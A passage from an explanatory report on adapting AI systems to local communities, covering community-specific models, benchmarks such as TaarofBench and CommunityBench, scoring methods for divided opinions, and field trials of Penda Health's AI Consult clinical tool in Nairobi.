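Values that developers have carefully collected from several groups can still vanish if they train one model on all of them. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) avoids this by leaving the general model unchanged and adding a small model for each community. The researchers made six of these by fine-tuning copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media. Each small model comments on the user's question, and the general model uses the comments in one of three ways:

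- To cover a range of views, it reads all the comments and writes one answer that reflects them.
- To follow one community, it picks the comment that best represents that community and answers from it.
- To represent a population, it works out the probability of each possible answer once for every comment. The system then averages the results: d = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the set of probabilities after comment i and wᵢ is that community's share of the population.

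In the earlier example of pooled training, this average would match the pooled result of 74% for direct advice, but the smaller group B's figure of 20% remains a separate part of the system. A developer can use that part alone when serving B, or change the weights in the average without retraining.

In one test, models had to decide whether a value supported an action, opposed it or could do either. ChatGPT was right 60% of the time by default, 66% with an added instruction to reflect diverse values, and 73% with the community models. On survey questions from around the world, the method brought the models' answers closer to national results by an average of 14.9%. The improvement was largest for the United States (25.8%) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3%), as one would expect from community models trained mostly on American sources. With one version of Llama 2, the answers moved further from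 Nigerian opinion.

Adding a community model trained on descriptions of African culture reduced the distance from survey answers in Nigeria and Kenya by an average of 6.7%, while results for unrelated countries stayed about the same. A similar Asian model reduced the distance for Japan and India by 5.2%. These results are the strongest argument for the modular design because they show that a developer can improve the system for one group without making it worse for others. But a single model for all of Africa represents communities very coarsely.

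The general model also still writes the final answer. When it combined the community models' comments, its answer reflected only about half of them, and about a third of its sentences drew on none of them. A community can therefore have its own model and still be left out of the answer. Running every community model for each question also takes more computation, and a hateful group could train a model as easily as any other group.

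These experiments used models that are now old, and the comparison prompt only asked for diversity in general terms. Current models come fairly close to a country's survey answers when the prompt names the country, so separate models may now have less of an advantage in matching national averages. Separate models are easier to justify for groups that a general model has learned little about, though those groups also have the least text to train on. Researchers often reuse existing community models. *VITAL* (2025), a test of whether models reflect different views on health, used the same news-based and cultural community models instead of training new ones on health communities.

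Newer work tries to get similar results from fewer models. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to present several views itself, so no other model is needed to summarise them. *CoCoA* (2026) compares ten adapters, one for each language setting, with a single adapter trained on all ten settings. The shared adapter reduced one measure of cultural bias by about 91% as much as the separate adapters did. On another measure, where 50 means balance, the separate adapters scored 50.3 and the shared one 56.2, leaning towards other cultures. Just over half of that gap came from using the same training weights in every setting, and the rest may be interference between the settings. One practical advantage of a shared adapter is that the system does not need to know which setting a user belongs to.

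Developers also have to decide where one community ends and the next begins. In *RedditPersona*, Ghaffari, Hosio and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on 112 Reddit communities grouped in five ways, including by forum, subject matter and who replies to whom. Under every grouping, adapters whose output was easier to link to its community produced text less like real members' writing overall. A model can apparently become more recognisable by exaggerating a community's habits, so aiming for a distinctive local voice may produce a caricature.

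### Comparing the methods

The table lists the methods roughly in order of cost, with the three ways of learning values at the end. The costs are relative judgements, because the projects did not publish comparable budgets.

| Method | What it changes | Data needed | Cost | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Knowledge, aim or both | A few rules or examples | Very low | The model's trained habits persist, or the list outgrows the prompt |
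| Glossary | Knowledge | Local words and their equivalents | Low | No well-supported language to translate into |
| Retrieval from approved documents | Knowledge, and the aim if the store is restricted | Current, vetted local documents | Low to moderate, with constant upkeep | Missing documents or the wrong passage |
| Combining existing models | Knowledge | Test material in the local language | Moderate | Errors pass from one model to the next |
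| Routing to people | Who answers | Labelled messages (about 100,000 for PROMPTS) | Moderate to train, high to staff | Missed emergencies or overloaded staff |
| Fine-tuning or adapters | Knowledge, aim or both | Good local examples | High, mostly for preparing data | Slow or expensive to run, and soon out of date |
| Continued pre-training | Mainly knowledge | A large body of local text | Very high | A newer general model overtakes it |
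| New speech model | Knowledge, and the aim if the task differs | Many recordings (about 2,500 hours for ReadAI) | Very high | Recordings that do not match real conditions |
| Density-guided optimisation | Aim | A large record of accepted replies | Moderate, with little labelling | Treats what is common or powerful as what people value |
| Ranked values, as in Re³Culture | Nothing until someone trains or instructs a model with them | Members' principles, rankings and answers | High in participants' time | Country-wide data may not fit a smaller community |
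| Separate community models | Aim, and some knowledge | A body of text from each community | High to run | The general model ignores comments, or the groups are too broad |

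## Testing a model against a community's own judgements

A developer who has added a glossary or fine-tuned a model on local text still does not know whether its answers suit the people who will read them. One way to find out before launch is to give the model a set of situations and compare its responses with the judgements of community members. Such a test has four parts:

- Items: questions or situations, ideally ones that members actually face.
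- Judgements: members' views on which response is right or best.
- A score: a rule that turns the comparison into a number.
- A human baseline: how well members, and preferably outsiders too, do on the same items.

Evaluators can easily overlook how often community members agree with one another. Without that baseline, a score of 60% could mean that the model predicts the community's judgements poorly, or that members often disagree.

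### A test of Persian politeness

*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) presents a test with all four parts. It covers taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time", the passenger should insist on paying. A model that thanks the driver and accepts the free ride would be polite by most standards but wrong in Iran.

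The test, TaarofBench, has 450 role-play scenarios on subjects such as gifts, bills and compliments. Taarof is expected in 70% of them. In the rest it would be out of place, such as when an employee offers the boss a traditional tea and refusing it could seem disrespectful. The researchers took the expected behaviour from 15 academic and cultural sources, and five native Persian speakers reviewed the scenarios. Each model wrote a reply, and GPT-4 judged whether it matched the expected behaviour. GPT-4 agreed with human judgements on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

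For the baseline, 33 people (11 in each group below) responded to 30 of the scenarios.

| Who responded | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models, in English | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned on Persian text. The best model did about as well as the non-Iranians. Native speakers departed from the expected behaviour almost one time in five, perhaps because written accounts of taarof are stricter than everyday practice. A score of 100% would therefore be the wrong target, since even a model that scored 95% would follow those accounts more closely than Iranians do.

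All five models did better when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, higher than the heritage speakers scored on the English version. The English test therefore underestimated what some models could do for Persian speakers, and developers should test in the language users will write in.

General measures of politeness were a poor guide to whether replies met Persian expectations. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met those expectations. A model can also behave correctly for the wrong reason. In one scenario, a woman offers to pay for dinner. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as custom requires, but explained that the man customarily covers the meal, although the custom in that scenario is the same for men and women. A score based only on behaviour would count the reply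 as a success.

Sadr and colleagues also used the test to compare ways of adapting Llama 3. Adding 12 examples to the prompt raised the model's accuracy on taarof scenarios it had not trained on from 37.2% to 57.6%, and further training on preferred and rejected replies raised it to 79.5%. The training scenarios came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned this type of question better than it learned taarof. Each scenario also has only one turn, while a real exchange of offers and refusals usually takes several.

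*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench and tests based on lists of proverbs as too narrow for judging cultural alignment. The criticism is fair if someone uses a score from such a test to claim that a model suits Iran. However, a narrow test can be more useful than a broad one for a company building a taxi or restaurant assistant, because a failure shows what needs fixing.

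### Scoring a model when members disagree

Each taarof scenario has one expected response. On many other questions, community members disagree, and a model may need to predict how they are divided. Suppose 70% of a community prefers answer A, 20% prefers B and 10% prefers C, while a model predicts 95%, 4% and 1%.

Top-choice accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most likely answer is the community's favourite. The model is right on this item because A is both its most likely answer and the community's favourite.

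Kendall's tau compares the order of the answers. It takes every pair of answers and checks whether the model and the community rank the two the same way:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The result runs from −1 to 1. The model ranks all three pairs correctly, so it gets 1.

Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the shares themselves. If p is the community's set of shares, q is the model's and m is the average of the two, then

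JSD = ½ × Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ ÷ mᵢ) + ½ × Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ ÷ mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In this example m is (0.825, 0.12, 0.055), the two sums are 0.068 and 0.105, and the divergence is about 0.087 bits. The table compares this model with two other invented ones.

| Predicted shares for A, B and C | Top choice | Kendall's tau | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
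| 95%, 4%, 1% | Right | 1 | 0.087 |
| 44%, 46%, 10% | Wrong | 0.33 | 0.060 |
| 33.3% each | None | 0 | 0.108 |

The first model is perfect on two of the scores, yet it predicts that only 5% of members prefer B or C, when 30% do. The second gets the favourite wrong but has the lowest divergence. Which model is better depends on its use. An assistant that must give one answer has to get the favourite right, while a tool that summarises residents' views before a meeting has to get the shares right. Divergence is a poor guide on its own, because a model that always predicts an even split scores only slightly worse on it than the first model.

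Tests of national values have a similar problem. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for all countries lay close together, near the middle of almost every scale. A country with moderate views could therefore seem well represented by a model that gives nearly the same answers for every country. The paper's alignment measure also accounts for how far a model's answers for a country differ from the global average.

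### Thousands of online communities

Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, applied all three scores to 12,149 items from 6,919 Reddit communities. A typical item has a post and four comments on it, which the researchers chose to differ in popularity and emotional tone. The model also receives a profile of the community's values and style, which GPT-4o wrote from popular posts and comments. There are four tasks:

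- pick the comment that the community preferred
- predict how support was divided among the comments
- work out which of several communities produced a given pattern of votes
- write a reply that suits the community.

Lin and Wei tested 17 models, including versions of Qwen, Llama, GLM and DeepSeek as well as GPT-4o and Grok-4. DeepSeek-V3 picked the preferred comment most often, 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Predicting how support was divided was harder, and the highest average tau was only 0.17, from Grok-4.

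DeepSeek-R1 shows the risk of relying on one score. It had the lowest divergence of the 17 models, but its tau was 0.01, and its top choice in this task was right only 9.6% of the time. Accuracy so far below guessing suggests a technical problem. Lin and Wei limited each output to 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text), and a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1 can use that many before it reaches an answer.

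CommunityBench has no human score on these tasks, so it is hard to say how bad the best model's 40.3% is. We can make a rough estimate from the votes, which were on average about as divided as a 60%, 20%, 10% and 10% split. With that split, a random member who picked their own favourite would match the community's top choice 60% of the time. The best model therefore probably did worse than an ordinary member would, but nobody has checked this with real members.

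Accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers, probably because models were trained on less text from them. The benchmark averages fewer than two items per community, so it can reveal a pattern across many communities but not whether a model suits any one of them. Even a test with 100 items from a single community would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

Two of the tasks measure the community's judgement less directly than they appear to. GPT-4o identified the right community 84.3% of the time, but it kept 92% of that accuracy when the researchers removed the vote shares, so it must have relied mostly on the subject matter or on text it remembered. In the writing task, three AI judges decided which reply better matched an AI-written profile of the community. Their majority verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators, but the annotators used the same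 profile and were not chosen for being members of the communities.

### Recognising what members value

A model that ranks posts or helps moderators has to recognise good contributions that people have already written. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities on gaming, science, politics, advice and general questions. Half the comments scored in the top 5% of their community and half in the bottom 70%. Leaving out the comments in between made the task easier than ranking a real discussion.

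The researchers compared models trained on all 15 communities with separate models for each one. The table shows how often each model ranked a highly rated comment above a low-rated one (its AUC). Guessing would score 0.5.

| Type of model | One model for all communities | Separate models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| BERT | 0.70 | 0.71 |
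| ModernBERT | 0.73 | 0.74 |

Separate models did better every time, but for the strongest type the difference was only 0.01. Goyal and colleagues conclude that a single model for a whole platform may be inherently limited, but such a small difference is weak support for that claim. A better argument for separate models is that each did slightly better with about a fifteenth of the training data.

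Prompting large general models worked less well. Given a description of the community and the comment being answered, GPT-4o reached 0.62, GPT-4o-mini 0.59 and GPT-5-mini 0.55. With the same information, two much smaller fine-tuned models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, reached 0.71 and 0.70. With plain prompts, the large models rejected more than 80% of the comments that communities had rated highly. The researchers read 150 of GPT-4o's mistakes and found that it often rejected short jokes, casual swearing and references that only regulars would understand. On r/AskHistorians, where members expect expert answers, it sometimes accepted comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

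The 80% figure probably understates the models' ability to judge comments. The prompt asked whether a comment was in the top 5% of its community, but half of the comments in the test were. A model that applied the 5% threshold literally would reject most comments, even if it could tell fairly well which were better. Other prompts, such as one that gave the model a framework of human values, reduced the miss rate by nearly 30 percentage points. Fine-tuning, by contrast, also taught the small models how often to answer yes.

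These scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. In Goyal and colleagues' test, however, GPT-5-mini did worse than the older GPT-4o, which suggests that a newer model does not necessarily have better knowledge of local norms. But GPT-5-mini is a small model, so the comparison is weak evidence about the largest new ones.

### Letting members write the test

Researchers chose the items in TaarofBench, CommunityBench and VASTU. *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) instead lets Wikipedia editors build a dataset for testing the software that flags harmful edits. An editor who comes across a suitable edit adds it to the dataset, labels it as damaging or not, judges whether its author acted in good faith, and records any doubt. Other editors add their own labels. The editors then discuss the edit and agree on a shared label, but the individual labels remain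 in the data.

Keeping the individual labels makes it possible to distinguish two kinds of disagreement. When editors disagree, the case is probably ambiguous if they are unsure, but they probably have different standards if they are confident. For example, one edit split a link in two. Some editors considered this damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others thought it made the text easier to read and pointed out that the guideline was not strictly mandatory.

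In a field study of about a week, 12 Wikipedia editors labelled 757 edits, rewrote the label definitions and decided which edits belonged in the dataset. To check the results, the researchers took 33 edits on which the new labels differed from those of an older system, in which only one editor labelled each edit. Five other editors judged these edits afresh through Wikipedia's usual discussion process, and their conclusions mostly matched the new labels.

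The editors' dataset also changed which model looked better. Wikipedia had long used the ORES model, which learned from editors' explicit labels. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed a replacement, Revert-Risk, which learned from the record of which edits other people had undone. Its developers reported that it beat ORES in almost all scenarios when they tested both against that record. On the editors' dataset, ORES did better, with an AUC of 0.84 against 0.79 for Revert-Risk. In one case, Revert-Risk flagged an edit that repaired vandalism. The flag matched the record because the vandal had undone the repair.

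ORES may have had some advantage, since it was trained on labels similar to those in the test. A dozen active editors are also a small sample of Wikipedia's editors. Still, the software was meant to identify damage, and the editors had judged damage directly.

### A larger test in India

Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in rural and disadvantaged communities for digital work, launched a much larger project in 2025 with CIP and Microsoft Research India. *Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, describes the method. The team interviewed 14 civil-society organisations about the questions people ask on health, law, education and finance, and about what makes an answer good or bad. Paid native speakers then wrote questions they would really want to ask. One person who disliked taking tablets asked in Kannada how to control diabetes without them. Another, who preferred computing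 but whose family wanted a doctor, asked in Marathi how to choose a career. Reviewers rejected anything that resembled an exam question. The final set has 23,785 questions in 11 languages, including Indian English.

Native speakers rated the answers of 14 models from 1 to 3 on content, language, whether they would trust the answer, and whether it showed an understanding of their local context. The overall score is the average of the four ratings. For example, an answer scores 2.5 if it is too long (2), has no language errors (3), needs checking before the reader would trust it (2) and shows a full understanding of the local context (3).

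Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored highest, at 2.68, and GPT-5 scored lowest, 0.25 points behind. The gap between the best and worst models was widest on local context, at 0.30 points. AI judges also rated the answers, and their ratings differed significantly from those of the native speakers. This is a reason for caution when developers use AI judges to save money on human ones, as in TaarofBench and CommunityBench, because a judge that works in English may be less reliable in Assamese.

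The team asked raters about trust because, in a pilot, raters without expert knowledge had found it hard to judge facts. GPT-5's low rank therefore does not show that its answers were less accurate, and a wrong answer could score well if it was fluent and familiar. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*, the project's later stages include taking a representative sample of community ratings back to experts in each field. This check is particularly important for questions like the one about diabetes.

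Samiksha is better at detecting missing context than value misalignment. Most of its ratings concern whether an answer is clear, complete and locally relevant, which nearly everyone wants. But on the question about a career, one rater might want the chatbot to support the young person's choice and another might want it to respect the family's, and the average score would not show this conflict. Participants also had less control than the Wikipedia editors. They supplied the questions, the ratings and many of the criteria, but the research partners chose the models and turned the ratings into scores.

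### Votes are not values

Most large tests rely on votes, but people vote for different reasons. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that a comment's score depends partly on when someone posted it, how visible it was and whether people followed earlier votes. A joke can also get more votes than a careful answer, even if members would rather get the careful answer from an advice service.

CommunityBench has a further difficulty because Reddit publishes only the difference between votes for and against a comment. A score of 5 could come from 10 votes for and 5 against (67% approval) or from 100 for and 95 against (51%). Lin and Wei used a statistical method to estimate the missing counts, then converted the estimated votes for each comment into shares. But people on Reddit vote on whichever comments they happen to see rather than choosing one out of four, so these shares are not quite the same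 as poll results.

Votes do have advantages. Like the accepted replies in Gerard and Volkova's training method, they include the judgements of people who would never join a labelling project. They are also plentiful. VASTU has about 100 times as many comments as Wikibench has edits. Votes also record reactions to a real discussion, while people who label examples for researchers may give the answer that seems respectable.

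As a sensible compromise, a developer can ask members to label a few hundred items and check whether the votes lead to the same conclusions. If they do, the developer can use votes for the rest. Wikipedia's record of undone edits would have failed this check, because it ranked a different model first than the editors' labels did.

### Online groups are not places

A Reddit community also differs from a village. People join it because they share an interest, and they can leave if they dislike its norms. Villagers may depend on the same clinic and council as neighbours they disagree with. Their disagreements therefore matter more, and there is seldom a public record of them. Lin and Wei acknowledge that their Reddit results may not carry over to other platforms or languages.

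Online communities have their own norms, and software that moderates them should be tested against those norms. However, a good score on r/personalfinance does not show that a model can advise a savings group in Bihar. The lower accuracy in small Reddit communities suggests that a model would do worse for a village with little text online.

The procedure transfers more easily. Samiksha comes closer to testing for a place, although a group as large as all Hindi speakers includes people with very different lives. A district could use the same steps on a smaller scale, with questions from its own residents and ratings from people in several villages. It could also keep each person's ratings, as Wikibench does, to see whether a low average means everyone found an answer mediocre or half objected to it.

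### When the wording changes the score

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, raise a more technical objection, which applies most strongly to tests that ask models survey questions. They gave 180 opinion questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. Neither change affects a question's meaning, yet the models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries.

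Adding an answer option can also change a test's result. Earlier research had found that GPT-4o seemed to value human lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they forced the model to favour one country over another. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

The researchers also tested whether a few questions can represent a whole culture. They grouped countries by their scores on six standard dimensions of values, then tried to recover those groups from only some of the dimensions. With just one or two, the results were close to random for both people and models. A model that matches a community on family life may therefore differ from it on authority or risk.

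These findings are a good reason to distrust rankings in which models are separated by a few points. Nguyen and Ahmad later found that the tone of the instructions can change a model's position on a map of national values, which is another reason for distrust. But Khan and colleagues say that models may be consistent in particular circumstances, and they do not dismiss such tests. They recommend that researchers publish their plans in advance and actively look for changes that would overturn their results.

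The problem arises partly because countries differ only slightly in these surveys. On Khan and colleagues' scale, the typical difference was 0.114, about a third of one step on a four-point question, so a little noise can hide it. Noise matters less when a test covers behaviour on which members and outsiders clearly differ, as in TaarofBench, where native speakers and non-Iranians were about 40 percentage points apart.

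Testing behaviour instead of survey answers does not remove the problem completely. Khan and colleagues also asked models to assess cover letters written to express different cultural values. The ratings changed with the rating scale, the role the model was told to play, and whether it had to explain its reasoning first. People's survey answers also depend on such details, so community members should take the same versions of the test as the model to show how much variation is normal.

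The test's format should also match the planned use. If a system can decline to choose, the test should include a neutral option. A forced choice is closer to what a system will do when it must rank patients or applicants, so a leaning that appears only when it is forced to choose still matters. A developer can then repeat the test with the options reversed and the questions reworded. If one model's lead over another disappears, the test gives no reason to prefer that model.

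## Evaluating a system in the place where it is used

A model can pass a test that community members wrote and still help nobody. The test does not include a slow connection, a clinician in a hurry or a patient who ignores the advice. To find out whether a system helps, someone has to study it in use, and such an evaluation has five steps:

1. Name the community and the benefit that the system should bring.
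2. List the ways in which the system may not suit the place.
3. Run a limited trial, preferably with a comparison group.
4. Measure what happens to people, and collect their complaints.
5. Decide who may change or stop the system.

Organisers should agree on the fifth step, the grounds for stopping, before the trial begins, because agreement is harder once money and reputations depend on the result.

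### Naming the community and the benefit

Researchers often skip even the first step. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (Nemkova, Indukuri and Charles, 2026) reviews 112 papers from 2015 to 2026 on "agentic" AI for social good, meaning systems that pursue a goal through tasks such as planning, monitoring and advising. Two language models coded each paper from its title and abstract, and one researcher coded 50 of them without seeing the models' labels. The researchers also checked by hand whether each paper specified a place.

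Nemkova and colleagues found that 82 papers (73%) gave no geographic setting and another 16 claimed a global or similarly broad scope. The remaining 14 named a particular country, city, region or population, although the paper's breakdown by subject lists only nine. Papers about institutions and social policy gave some geographic scope, however broad, 13% of the time, compared with 37% for health and welfare and 40% for physical and ecological subjects. They consider this backwards, because a system that helps run a public institution depends heavily on local law and politics.

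Only 28 papers (25%) reported any real-world test, and only five of those involved a field deployment. Papers that named a place were about as likely to report a test as those that did not (29% compared with 25%).

A paper may name the village involved in its main text rather than its abstract, and many of the papers were early proposals that were not ready to be deployed. The figures therefore show how researchers present their work, not what share of systems in use have been properly evaluated. But researchers usually claim a social benefit in the abstract, so it is reasonable to expect them to say there who benefits.

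Nemkova and colleagues propose that every such paper report:

- the intended setting and the community affected
- the claimed social benefit and the evidence for it
- the part that stakeholders played in defining the problem and overseeing the system
- the reasons for the system's design and degree of autonomy, including how people can detect failures and contest its outputs
- limitations and known failures.

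They add that the evidence should match the claim. A simulation can show that software agents coordinate well, but not that a community is better off. They also want researchers to publish accounts of failed deployments and decisions not to deploy. The standard is modest, since a researcher could meet it by reporting that the community played no part.

### Listing likely mismatches

For the second step, *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure called context alignment, designed for robots that keep learning after release. The paper leaves open whether the procedure would suit systems based on language models, but it doesn't seem to require a robot.

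Developers first document what the system can do and what they still don't know about it. A group of people who understand the setting, such as practitioners, regulators and social scientists, then lists every mismatch it can think of and rates how likely and severe each would be. Finally, the group decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, could become acceptable if someone reduces it, or is unacceptable, in which case the system should not be used in this setting.

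In the third case, the group can change the setting or send the system back to its developers. Changing the setting might mean limiting who can use the system or starting in a closed test area. Van Lier and colleagues warn that changing the setting can create extra work for staff, and recommend it only if the system is the best option for the job. Nurses in the Thai eye-screening trial did this kind of extra work when they retook photographs the software had rejected.

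Van Lier and colleagues call a remaining risk acceptable if it is limited, justified and open to reassessment. To judge whether a risk is limited, the group must consider how many people are exposed, how vulnerable they are, whether the harm is reversible and whether small harms could add up, as well as the risk's likelihood and severity. Justification depends on who bears the risk, who had the power to accept it and who can get redress. By this standard, a health adviser that often asks callers to repeat themselves might be acceptable, but one that tells a woman with heavy bleeding to stay at home might not be, even if it does so very rarely.

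Experts can miss things that any resident knows, for example that several families share one phone. Kennedy and Vargas Campos (2024), in *Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety*, argue that communities should themselves adapt the general lists of harms that AI developers use. They take the term "vernacularizing" from anthropologists of human rights, who use it to describe how people adopt a general principle and rework it to fit their own institutions.

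Kennedy and Vargas Campos use the example of misinformation in schools. A general list describes the harm as false or inaccurate beliefs. In a school, misinformation can also weaken pupils' trust in their teachers and leave gaps in the knowledge that later lessons require, and teachers may get the blame for the software's mistakes. A school that had listed these harms would know to monitor more than the accuracy of the answers. However, they derived the example from writing on education rather than from work with a particular school, so it shows only what such a process might produce. They acknowledge that the process is expensive, and that communities with bad experiences of research may refuse to take part.

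In the European Union, part of this second step will become a legal duty. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services and some lenders and insurers to assess the impact on fundamental rights before they use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, the specific risks to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how they will handle complaints. The article does not require them to consult the people affected.

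The duty was due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments have moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The December 2027 date appears to apply here, because Article 27 concerns uses that the Act lists, such as deciding who receives public benefits. A separate article requires developers to ensure that the remaining risk is judged acceptable, but as van Lier and colleagues point out, the Act does not fully settle what "acceptable" means.

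### An AI consultation aid in Nairobi

Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, has evaluated an AI system in use more thoroughly than most organisations. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. The system, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a clinical officer's notes during the visit and look for mistakes. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert for a serious one. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can then ignore it.

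Penda began with a safety audit of an earlier version. Its quality team reviewed 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. The audit was sensible, but so small that it could not rule out a true rate of harmful advice as high as about 3%. In a network with 1,000 daily visits, that rate would mean harmful advice in the care of about 30 patients a day.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) then studied a wider rollout. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording its alerts without showing them. The study covered almost 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The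 table shows the results from March onwards, after a month in which clinicians got used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with the tool | 95% confidence interval | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 22–41% | 11 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 1–19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7–24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7–18% | 14 |

Based on these figures, the doctors found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so their standard was demanding. They agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, but this probably did not favour either group, since they did not know which clinicians had the tool. A more serious concern is that the doctors judged written notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in the records and not in the care. OpenAI also funded the study,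 took part in the analysis and selected the doctors.

When Penda phoned patients eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda reached fewer than 40% of patients.

Another result shows why patients' reactions cannot be the only measure. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. An evaluator who counted only returning customers might have rewarded overprescribing.

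### Fitting the tool to the clinics

Penda used a general model with no further training. Its instructions to the model included Kenyan clinical guidelines, local disease patterns and Penda's own procedures. Most of the other changes concerned the clinicians' working day:

- **Starting the check.** With an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button for advice, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically.
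- **Timing.** Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. The final version ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the notes.
- **Thresholds.** Early red alerts demanded fuller patient histories than Penda's clinicians could realistically record, so the team made the rule more lenient. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that the clinics could not perform.
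- **Speed.** Staff who watched clinicians at work found that answers were arriving too late, which testing before launch had not revealed. Engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds.

The clinics also had to adapt to the tool. Some clinicians used to write their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, and Penda coached them to write during the visit. Penda also showed clinicians how often they left serious alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. At the start, about 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with an unresolved red alert. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the alerts were hidden.

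The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, and Korom and colleagues credit the coaching for much of the difference. The evidence for this is suggestive but not conclusive, because the confidence intervals for the two periods overlap and engineers were also improving the software during the first month. The comparison group received no such coaching, so the study measured the combined effect of the tool and the coaching. A clinic that installed only the software might see less improvement.

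Clinicians still asked for the tool to follow Kenyan guidelines more closely, including those on meningitis and heart attacks, and to recommend only drugs they could get. Visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

### The later randomised trial

Patient outcomes were the main measure in a second study at Penda, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham BRC's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026).

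Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. It had failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the group without it. The two groups were spread differently across the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool but 9% in the other group. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. In absolute terms, the interval runs from 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

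Clinicians' documented decisions did improve, as in the earlier study. In 2,000 visits that experts reviewed, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were each about 70% higher with the tool. Several things may explain why patients did not clearly benefit. Few treatments failed in either group, so there was little room for improvement, and Penda's standards were already fairly high. Two weeks is also too short to see most of the benefit of treating a condition such as high blood pressure.

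Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. Experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

Reviewers attributed no serious harm to the tool, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. Running the model cost about four cents per patient, and patients in the group with the tool spent 15 cents less on antibiotics. The comparison is encouraging, although the four cents do not cover software, training or staff time.

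Individual cases can give a different impression. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a Nairobi clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis. The infant may have benefited greatly, and a 14-day measure could easily miss that. But one case cannot show how often the tool helps in this way, or how often an alert misleads a clinician.

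Measuring the most serious outcomes directly may be impractical. Agweyu and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as death. Most organisations will have to choose an outcome that is common enough to measure and still matters to the people concerned.

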